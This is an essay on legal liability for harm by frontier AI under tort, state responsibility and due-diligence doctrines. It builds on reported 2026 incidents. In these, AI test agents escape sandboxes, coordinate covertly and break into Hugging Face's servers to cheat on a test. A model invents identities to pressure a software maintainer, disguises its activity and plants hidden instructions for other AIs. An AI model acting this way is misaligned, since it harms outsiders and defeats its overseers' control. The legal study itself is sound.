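# State, command and corporate responsibility as models of liability for harm by frontier AI

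## Who could answer for harm by an AI system, and a case from July 2026

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it and sometimes by being punished. An AI system cannot bear that duty because it is not a legal person, owns nothing that a court could order it to hand over, and cannot be imprisoned. A person, a company or a state therefore has to answer for harm caused by an AI system. States already answer for what their soldiers and police do, commanders for the crimes of their troops, and employers for the careless acts of their employees. Lawyers and legislators are now asking how far these rules extend to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them. An AI agent plans and takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction.

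### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to. OpenAI was running the test itself, to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. In a first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the filters that block high-risk hacking activity in its public products, because it wanted to find the limit of what the models could do.

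The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet, and each was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. When they got stuck, agents exploited flaws in a piece of shared software that the sandboxes could reach, and used it to get onto the internet and leave one another messages. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for material that would let them cheat on the test. They used exposed login credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on dozens of its servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. Most of them already had the answer they needed,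 but continued because they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. A few agents declined to take part, and at least one noted in its written reasoning that the access was "arguably unauthorized".

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's monitoring, which was partly AI, flagged the intrusion, and how its staff then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the matter to law enforcement. They could not tell whose model was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. For several days, Hugging Face could describe the intrusion in some detail but had nobody to hold liable for it.

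OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of that activity, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI has since locked away the research model, paused its largest planned training run and required monitoring of the models' written reasoning in tests of this kind.

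On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve all documents on the intrusion, on earlier incidents and on safety concerns about model testing, and warned of court sanctions if it did not. This request matters because one company holds nearly all the evidence of what the agents did and who knew. The letter also demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show that it had them under control, and named consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes that the company might have broken. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

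Two lawsuits followed. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September. The group argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and wants a court order against the practices that led to the intrusion (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general sued on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, which means endangering or obstructing the public at large. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face is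 not the plaintiff in either case, and its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

### Developer, cloud host, deployer and user

The Hugging Face case is unusually simple because OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set their tasks. More often, these roles are split among several parties. The developer trains the model and decides whether and how to release it. A cloud host supplies the computers it runs on. The deployer, a company or public body, uses the model in a product or operation, and the user gives the deployed system its task.

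Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which a user asked an AI agent to get them a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed a customer who had a place. If that customer sought redress, the user could reply that they made an ordinary request and never mentioned hacking. A deployer that had built the agent on someone else's model might reply that it had no way to inspect or retrain that model. The developer could answer that it sold a general tool and that the deployer chose which websites and accounts the agent could access. The cloud host could say that it only rented out machines. All of these replies may be true, but if a court accepted them all, the customer would get no redress and none of the four would have a reason to behave differently next time.

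Responsibility is even harder to assign when a model's weights are freely downloadable, because the developer cannot see who is running the model or withdraw it. Even in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could blame the maker of the shared software whose flaw let the agents out. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for hosts and deployers whose own choices contributed, which is a view about what the law should do. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, interviewed for *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), considers it unsettled whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

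### Fault, causation and other people's wrongs

Most claims of this sort would be in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. The most common is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law recognizes. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove a breach, because the defendant is liable for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Courts have traditionally limited strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals, that remain dangerous even when done carefully.

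Whether frontier AI belongs on that list is in dispute. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to put it there under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has hardly settled what careful practice is. Lior thinks this difficulty is manageable. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event without examining the software. The inference is weaker when an agent escapes through flaws nobody knew of, because that could happen to a careful developer too.

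To prove causation, a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had acted properly. Courts also limit how far responsibility runs, usually by asking whether harm of that kind was foreseeable, or whether a later event, such as another person's deliberate act, broke the chain of causation. On the first point, OpenAI has supplied evidence against itself. Its system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on this test. When the company later applied its current version to the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Ordinary filters would have spoiled a test of maximum hacking ability, as OpenAI can fairly say, but monitoring would not have, so a negligence claim would probably focus on the lack of monitoring. On the second point, a defendant might argue that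 the agent's own choices broke the chain. Lotz notes that a California law signed in 2025 rules out one version of this argument by barring defendants from escaping liability on the ground that the AI acted on its own, though the claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

So far the defendant answers for its own conduct, but a defendant can also be liable for someone else's wrong. Suppose a delivery firm's driver injures a cyclist. If the firm hired the driver knowing he was drunk, it is liable for its own carelessness. If it hired a sober, well-trained driver who looked away for a second, the firm did nothing wrong but is still liable in most legal systems. This second kind of liability requires that someone else committed a wrong, as the driver did here. An AI agent doing the driving owes no legal duties and so, on a conventional view, cannot breach one.

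### Three doctrines

Under the international law of state responsibility, a state answers for breaching an international obligation, primarily to the state it has injured. The conduct must be attributable to the state, meaning that the law treats it as the state's own. The conduct of state organs, such as the army, ministries and courts, is always attributable, as is the conduct of private persons who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Other private conduct is not, but the state may still have breached a duty of its own if it failed to make the efforts a careful state would make to prevent the harm. A responsible state must stop the breach and make reparation by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong. It is not punished, and often no court has the power to hear the case.

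Command responsibility is personal criminal liability, punishable by prison. A military commander, or a civilian superior with comparable control, answers before a national or international criminal court for war crimes and other international crimes that subordinates committed. Prosecutors must prove both the subordinates' crimes and the superior's own failure, which is usually summarized this way: the superior knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. For civilian superiors, prosecutors must prove somewhat more than "should have known" under the statute of the International Criminal Court. Lawyers still argue over whether the doctrine makes superiors liable for their own fault or for someone else's, because it requires both a subordinate's crime and a lapse by the superior.

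Vicarious liability, an employer's liability for its employees, is the most ordinary of the three, and civil courts routinely hear such cases. The employer must pay damages to the injured person for a tort that an employee committed in the course of the job, even if it hired, trained and supervised the employee carefully.

| Doctrine | Who answers | To whom | For what | Is fault of one's own needed? | Sanction |
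|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | A state | The injured state, as a rule | Breaches of international law attributable to it, including its own failures to restrain private actors | Depends on the rule broken; for harm by private actors, usually a lack of due diligence | Duty to stop and make reparation |
| Command responsibility | A military or civilian superior | A criminal court | Subordinates' international crimes that the superior failed to prevent or punish | Yes | Prison |
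| Vicarious liability | An employer | The injured person | Employees' torts in the course of their work | No | Damages |

### What liability is for

Liability serves three aims. Compensation shifts a loss from the victim to someone who ought to bear it. Deterrence gives whoever could have prevented the harm a reason to prevent the next one. Blame is the public judgment that someone did wrong. One legal action can pursue all three, and California's suit comes close. It seeks the return of money that people and organizations lost, a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A legal outcome can also easily serve one aim without another. A company whose insurer pays every claim at a flat premium compensates its victims but has little reason to become more careful. A commander's prison sentence expresses blame but doesn't compensate the victims.

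The choice among the doctrines for frontier AI depends mainly on how well each deters harm. Hugging Face contained the damage in July, but an agent that shut down a hospital's emergency room or a bank, two examples Senator Josh Hawley gave at a September hearing, could do harm that money repairs badly or that no company could afford to repair. A better incentive to prevent harm also seems likely to have helped in July. OpenAI reports that the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. The company had these safeguards but did not use them on internal tests, where the risk fell partly on outsiders. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the same complaint, that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from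 OpenAI's experiments.

### The turn to liability in autumn 2026

By then the US administration had made liability its preferred answer to AI risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland reports that President Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the president's new AI task force told companies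 to report incidents at once and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

The policy assumes that existing law covers the harm, which legal experts doubted. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to provide when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as saying that an agent might do what the criminal law punishes in people, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more hopeful about the civil courts. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports his testimony at Hawley's hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices are flexible enough to support claims. Ohm still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, and members of both parties were already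 drafting bills on who should pay.

Weil and Ohm are partly discussing different areas of law. A developer that skipped its own monitoring can be liable for negligence, whatever the hacking statute requires. But a developer is not held liable for negligence if it took every reasonable precaution and its agent still broke into a hospital, or if it was careless but the victim cannot prove it.

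## When an AI system's conduct counts as the conduct of a state

A state is responsible for what its soldiers and officials do even if nobody can show that it was careless, and carelessness is often the hardest thing to prove when an AI agent causes harm. The main text is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), 59 articles drafted by the UN's expert body for codifying international law. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001 and commended them to governments, but left open whether to adopt them formally. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) records 154 references by courts, tribunals and other bodies to the articles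 and their commentaries up to January 2010.

### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is both attributable to it and a breach of one of its international obligations. If a national weather agency's AI model issues a bad forecast and a foreign farmer loses a crop, the forecast is attributable to the state but probably breaches no international obligation. If a criminal gang's AI agents shut down a foreign ministry, the attack would be unlawful if a state carried it out, but it is not attributable to a state.

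The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) set out when conduct is attributable to a state and leave the obligations themselves to treaties and customary law. Damage is not an element of a wrongful act. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, points out that a state can be responsible for a breach that injured nobody, and is not responsible for damage it caused without breaching an obligation. A wrongful act can therefore occur before an AI system is in use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Boutin argues that this duty extends to some military AI that is not itself a weapon. On that view, a party that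 adopted target-selection software without reviewing it would be in breach even before using it.

The general rules of state responsibility do not require intent or negligence, although a particular obligation may. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a protected group. But a state can breach the rule against flying military aircraft through another state's airspace without permission even through a navigator's honest mistake.

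### The rules of attribution

Five of the articles matter most for AI.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any state organ, at any level and whatever its function | A tax authority's agent freezes a foreign embassy's bank account |
| 5 | A body outside the state that has a legal power to exercise governmental authority, when it acts in that capacity | A private company with statutory power to decide visa applications uses a model to reject them |
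| 7 | Organs and empowered bodies that exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in their official capacity | A navy cyber unit with orders only to observe a foreign port's network uses its agent to shut the port down |
| 8 | Persons who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | An intelligence service tells a private laboratory to break into a foreign ministry with its agents |
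| 11 | Anyone, to the extent that the state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own | A government declares an AI company's attack on a foreign power grid to be a national operation and orders it to continue |

In each example a person or an organization links the AI system to the state, because the articles refer to organs, persons and entities but not to machines. Under Article 11, a state must do more than approve of conduct to adopt it as its own. When Iranian militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, treated the continuing occupation as Iran's own act. A government that merely congratulated an AI company whose agents had stolen data, or quietly used that data, would probably not have adopted the theft.

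### When a private laboratory's conduct becomes a state's

Private companies build most frontier AI, so whether a state is responsible for what their AI agents do depends largely on the meaning of "direction or control" in Article 8. Two international courts have interpreted this idea differently.

The stricter reading comes from the ICJ's judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to choose their targets. The court held that even this support did not make the contras' violations of the laws of war the conduct of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place.

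In *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test. It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia. The chamber held that an organized, hierarchical armed group acts for a state that has "overall control" of it. The state must finance, train, equip or otherwise support the group and also help organize, coordinate or plan its military activity, but it need not have ordered any particular act. For individuals and loosely organized groups, the chamber still required specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterward.

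The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in the *Bosnia Genocide* case (2007). It accepted that the test might be suitable for classifying a conflict, but held that a state is responsible for the conduct of private persons only if it gave instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which the violations occurred. The court therefore did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, although it found that Serbia had breached its own duty to try to prevent it. Effective control has remained the usual test under Article 8, and Eatwell's *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* describes it as the test for identifying a state's agents.

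Suppose a laboratory's AI agents break into a foreign electricity company. If the laboratory's home government had only licensed the laboratory, bought its products or invested in it, neither test would be met. The safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 also fall far short of both tests, because a promise about safety practices gives the government no control over a particular intrusion. If instead the defense ministry paid for the laboratory's hacking team, supplied it with classified information and helped plan its campaigns, that might amount to overall control, even if the ministry had never heard of the electricity company. It is uncertain whether a court would extend a test for armed groups to a business, though a business, like those groups, is organized and hierarchical.

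To show effective control, the injured state would need evidence about this particular intrusion, for example that the ministry chose the target, approved the method and could have called the agents off. Under the Commission's reading of Article 8, the conduct must also be an integral part of the operation that the state directed, not merely incidental to it. This condition matters for AI agents because they readily find routes that nobody planned. A ministry that had told the laboratory to map a telephone network could argue that the agents' detour into a hospital was not part of the operation. But it could not escape responsibility merely because the agents ignored one instruction during an operation that it controlled.

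The laboratory and the ministry would hold the evidence of a government's role. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had broken into its servers in July, and a foreign state in its position would have to identify the developer and then prove that role. That intrusion is not attributable to the United States under either test, at least on the published facts, because OpenAI designed and ran the exercise for its own purposes. If a laboratory became part of a ministry, Article 4 would apply and nobody would have to prove control.

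### Instrument or organ

It is harder to explain why a state should be responsible when an AI system run by one of its organs does something no official wanted. The more conventional explanation is that the system is an instrument. The international lawyer Milanovic (2020) starts from the premise that a state, being an abstraction, can act only through human beings. A soldier who fires a rifle is an organ of the state, so there is no need to treat the rifle as one. By the same reasoning, officials who set an AI agent to work act for the state, and what the agent then does is a result of their act.

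For military AI, Boutin bases attribution to the state on the human decision that shaped the outcome. A soldier who uses image recognition as an aid while also watching the scene remains in control, so attribution rests on the soldier's own conduct. The operator of an air-defense system in automatic mode has very little time or information with which to stop it, so attribution rests on the decision of the commanders or politicians who deployed the system and set its limits. When a system recommends targets for a person to approve, attribution depends on whether that person could really assess the recommendation or merely approved it. Boutin concludes that states face no "responsibility gap", since someone always decided to adopt the system. Other writers whom Boutin cites take the simpler view that whatever the armed forces do in their official capacity is the state's conduct, with or without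 AI.

Boutin's route depends on a causal link between a human act and the breach, and a government could argue that an agent's behaviour was surprising enough to break that link. But the articles on attribution do not require one. Causation matters elsewhere, for instance in Article 31, which requires a state to make reparation for injury caused by its wrongful act. The simpler view therefore fits the text better. If an organ ran the system as part of its work, an injured state should not also have to trace each of the system's steps to a human choice.

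The rival argument compares the AI system to a state official and relies on Article 7. Two Mexican officers demanded money from a French national, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and shot him when they did not get it. In 1929 a French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their rank and the means it gave them, although nobody had authorized the killing. The International Law Commission cites a parallel rule in the laws of war that makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, including acts against orders. An AI agent that uses a ministry's computers, accounts and access rights to pursue the ministry's task looks much like a disobedient officer. On this argument, the state is responsible for the agent's unauthorized acts even if no human chose or foresaw them.

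This has problems as a reading of the present articles. Article 7 applies to organs and to bodies with governmental authority, and Boutin reads "entity" throughout the articles as a collection of human beings. A state might pass a law that made an AI system an organ, since Article 4 includes any entity with that status in domestic law, but no court has had to consider such a law. Boutin discusses the related possibility of treating much more autonomous future systems as agents acting under the state's direction or control in the sense of Article 8, but is wary of it because it suggests that AI systems have a will of their own, supports giving them legal personality and distracts from keeping humans in charge.

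Comparing software with an official is still useful, even without treating it as one. A state is responsible for the conduct of a soldier who disobeys orders, even though it cannot fully control the soldier's will. It would be odd if the state were responsible for less when it replaced the soldier with software it chose, configured and switched on.

Whether an AI agent is treated as a state's instrument or as something like an official could change the result if an outsider hijacks it. Suppose a ministry's agent reads instructions that someone has hidden in a web page and then attacks a third country. If the agent is an instrument, the hijacker is like a thief who fires a stolen missile, and the ministry is responsible at most for failing to secure the agent. If the agent is like an official, the state is responsible for the attack, as it would be for the conduct of a customs officer whom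 a smuggler had tricked.

### Whether a malfunction is conduct

Both arguments face the objection that Article 2 requires an action or omission, and a machine's malfunction is neither. On this view, a failure in a missile's guidance is an event that happens to the state, so the state has not done anything.

Supporters of the instrument argument can reply that the launch was the act and the failure affected only its consequences. The articles also deal with accidents separately, in Article 23, which excuses a state if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The excuse applies to "an act of a State", so the drafters evidently thought that conduct could remain the state's even when such a force or event had intervened. The excuse is also narrow, since a state cannot use it if its own conduct, alone or in combination with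 other factors, caused the situation, or if it had assumed the risk. States do not always try to disown their accidents. When an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, India blamed a technical malfunction, expressed regret and later dismissed three air force officers.

The objection has more force when the question is whether the state breached an obligation. The laws of war forbid directing attacks at civilians, and a missile aimed at a tank that veered into a house because of a fault may not have been "directed" at the people inside. The strike is the state's conduct, but it may not have broken that rule. It might have broken others, such as the duty to take precautions in attack.

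The Article 7 comparison is harder to defend when an AI system malfunctions, because a soldier whose finger jerks during a seizure is hardly acting in an official capacity. But the incidents of 2026 were not malfunctions of that kind. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote working code and coordinated with one another over several days. They pursued the goal their testers had set by means the testers did not want, which is closer to an officer exceeding orders.

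### The British government's test of July 2026

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, had its own incident during a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organizations on the live internet. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

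In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a publicly used open-source program. It researched the program's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When challenged in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

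AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to keep away from real people, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour.

No court has ruled on the incident, so this is an analysis of the published facts, not a legal finding. AISI, where the incident was later studied (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*), is probably a state organ. It is a research organization within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Article 4 applies to organs whatever their function. Its staff's decisions to open the internet connection and run the models without live monitoring therefore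 probably count as conduct of the UK.

The agent's own steps are probably attributable too. Under the instrument argument, AISI is much like commanders who activate an automatic air-defense system, because it set the agent to work and gave it the means to reach outsiders. Under the Article 7 argument, it does not matter that AISI never approved the fake identities, because the agent used AISI's computers to complete AISI's task. Britain could hardly claim under Article 23 that meeting any obligation toward outsiders was materially impossible, because AISI could have kept the agent away from them by restricting its internet access. It also does not help Britain that two American companies had built the models, since AISI chose to run them. OpenAI's test in the same month is not attributable to any state, although it did more damage than AISI's, which was mostly unsuccessful.

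Whether the model believed the maintainer was real is irrelevant to attribution. It would matter only if the obligation required intent, and then a court would presumably look at the intentions of AISI's staff, who wanted to measure hacking ability. The model's own statements would be a poor substitute because its answers to direct questions did not match its behavior. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated, often on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. They replayed the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, the model then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it was left to continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added a section headed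 "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Britain's best defense is that it breached no international obligation. If the maintainer or the affected servers were abroad, the foreign state might claim a violation of its sovereignty. States disagree on whether sovereignty is a separate rule that cyber operations can break. France and the Netherlands say it is, but Britain has said since 2018 that it sees no specific prohibition on cyber operations short of unlawful intervention in another state's affairs. Many lawyers who accept the rule also look for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions. France requires only unauthorized entry into its systems, but a proposed code change that a maintainer can decline is not obviously an entry.

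Unlawful intervention requires coercion over matters a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system, and pressuring a software maintainer does not amount to that. A claim that Britain had used force would be weaker still. Human rights treaties protect privacy, so a maintainer in Britain might complain about the agent's research and its fake messages, but the case would be weak. A maintainer abroad would first have to show that Britain owed them protection under those treaties.

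Most likely, then, the agent's conduct counted as Britain's, but Britain was not internationally responsible for it. The lack of harm did not decide this, though more harm might have changed the result. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had then disabled hospital computers in France, France could have argued under its own view of sovereignty that Britain had broken international law, without having to prove that anyone at AISI intended the damage. Britain could have replied that it had never accepted such a rule.

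States have sometimes avoided this kind of argument by treaty. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. No comparable treaty exists for AI. Boutin suggests that states should debate strict liability for military AI and notes that it would require new rules. Until states agree on such rules, a state injured by another government's AI agent may do better to argue that the government failed in its own duty to take care.

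## A state's duty to prevent harm by AI companies on its territory

A state can break international law by failing to restrain a private company, even if the company's actions don't count as the state's own. Iran, for example, breached its duty to protect the US embassy in 1979 even before its leaders endorsed the occupation, because its authorities did nothing to stop the attack.

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead disabled a hospital in France, the French government could not have attributed OpenAI's test to the United States. But it could have relied on the no-harm rule to ask what the US government had done beforehand to keep such tests from harming outsiders. The rule requires a state to exercise due diligence, meaning the efforts a careful state would make, to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states. A state that makes those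 efforts has met its duty even if the harm still occurs.

### From smelter fumes to greenhouse gases

The no-harm rule comes from a dispute about air pollution. A privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, emitted sulfur dioxide that damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed by treaty in 1935 to submit the dispute to a tribunal, which awarded $78,000 for past damage in 1938. Its 1941 decision, summarized by UNEP (the UN's environment program), dealt with future harm. It held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. The tribunal set limits on the smelter's emissions and held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, without examining what Canada had known or how careful it had been.

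In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania's liability depended on whether it knew about mines in its waters. Two British destroyers struck mines there in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (1949) could not establish who had laid the mines, but held Albania responsible because a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Albania should have announced the minefield and warned the ships, which its lookouts had reported almost two hours before the first explosion.

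In the Corfu Channel case, Albania's control of its waters did not prove that it knew about the mines there. But a state's exclusive control of its territory keeps other states from collecting direct evidence there, so the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it left no reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and when the court's experts had a boat sail past a lookout post without lights on a moonless night, observers on shore could see and hear it. A state harmed by an AI agent would also need to be allowed to rely on circumstantial evidence.

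In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a privately owned mill that Uruguay had authorized on the river between them. The court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly and supervise private operators. A state must also assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border, although it can decide what the assessment contains. Uruguay had not informed Argentina properly before authorizing the mill, but Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution. Argentina received no compensation, and the mill kept running.

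In July 2025, the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion, requested by the UN General Assembly, on what states must do about climate change. Such opinions carry authority but do not bind states. The court said that a state that fails to regulate private companies' emissions breaches its own duty, whether or not the companies' conduct is attributable to it. It thereby rejected several governments' argument that they could not be responsible for those emissions. To meet this duty, a state must have a working system of rules, monitoring and enforcement.

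According to the 2025 opinion, the required level of care rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and with the state's resources. *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023) also lists the state's control over the source of the danger and the vulnerability of the people at risk. The opinion requires states to seek the scientific information they need to assess a danger and to use readily available technology against it, without waiting for full scientific certainty. Under *Corfu Channel* alone, a government might have been better off not inspecting AI companies, because it would then have known less, but the duty to seek information makes deliberate ignorance a poor defense.

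### The argument for a duty to regulate frontier AI

Applied to frontier AI, the argument has three premises:

1. Frontier AI creates a foreseeable risk of significant harm in other states.
2. The developer's home state is able to regulate the developer.
3. International law requires a state to take appropriate measures against foreseeable, significant harm abroad from activities that it can regulate.

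If all three are true, the home state must take appropriate measures, and it breaches international law if it does not.

**Whether the harm is foreseeable and significant.** The most ambitious version of the argument concerns human extinction. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) accept that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause it. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they argue is a general principle of international law. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. John McGinnis, one of the critics they quote, argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential risk is disputed, so regulation should wait until regulators know more.

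The climate opinion partly supports Druzin and colleagues, because it says a state may not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". But the court called its standard for climate change stringent because the science was settled, and it said only that precaution guides states "where applicable". There is no comparable agreement that AI could cause extinction.

The premise is easier to defend for intrusions into computer systems. After the OpenAI and AISI incidents of July 2026, another intrusion is plainly foreseeable, but the harm has been small so far. An injured state would argue that the next target could be a hospital or a power grid. The court considers probability and severity together, so a fairly low probability of harm on that scale could be enough.

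**Whether the home state can regulate the developer.** Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes systems that companies develop, train and deploy across several countries, and harm too widespread for any one state's courts and compensation schemes to handle. These objections are strong when an unknown person is running a downloaded model, but much weaker when a known company keeps the model on its own computers, as OpenAI did in July. Even when a developer gives its model away, its home government could have acted before the release.

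The US government has the means to regulate frontier AI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Political deadlock would not excuse a failure to regulate, since Article 32 of the Articles on State Responsibility prevents a state from relying on its internal law to justify a breach. If several states failed to regulate parts of the same operation, the injured state could pursue each one separately, as the court confirmed in 2025.

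The most serious legal objection is that the rule may not cover harm done by software. Fumes, mines, mill waste and greenhouse gases do physical harm, but the theft of a database does not. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The principle in *Corfu Channel* is broader, but it protects the rights of states, and stealing data from a private company may not infringe any of those rights.

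Governments disagree about whether there is a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Costa Rica, Estonia, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and several others say there is. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential restatement of the law on cyber operations by independent experts, takes the same view. The United States and Britain said in 2021 that they did not see enough state practice to establish such a duty. Britain did so even though it had won the *Corfu Channel* case. The American view matters more because many frontier developers are based in the United States.

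Coco and de Souza Dias argue in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* that a patchwork of older duties of diligence binds states whatever technology causes the harm, even if they have not agreed to a special cyber rule. Coco and Dias (2023) take the same approach to AI in *'Handle with Care'*, drawing on the no-harm rule, human rights law and the laws of war. This is the better view for attacks with physical effects, because a hospital that loses power is in the same position whether the cause was a flood from across the border or an AI agent. For pure data theft, the states that deny a duty have a stronger case.

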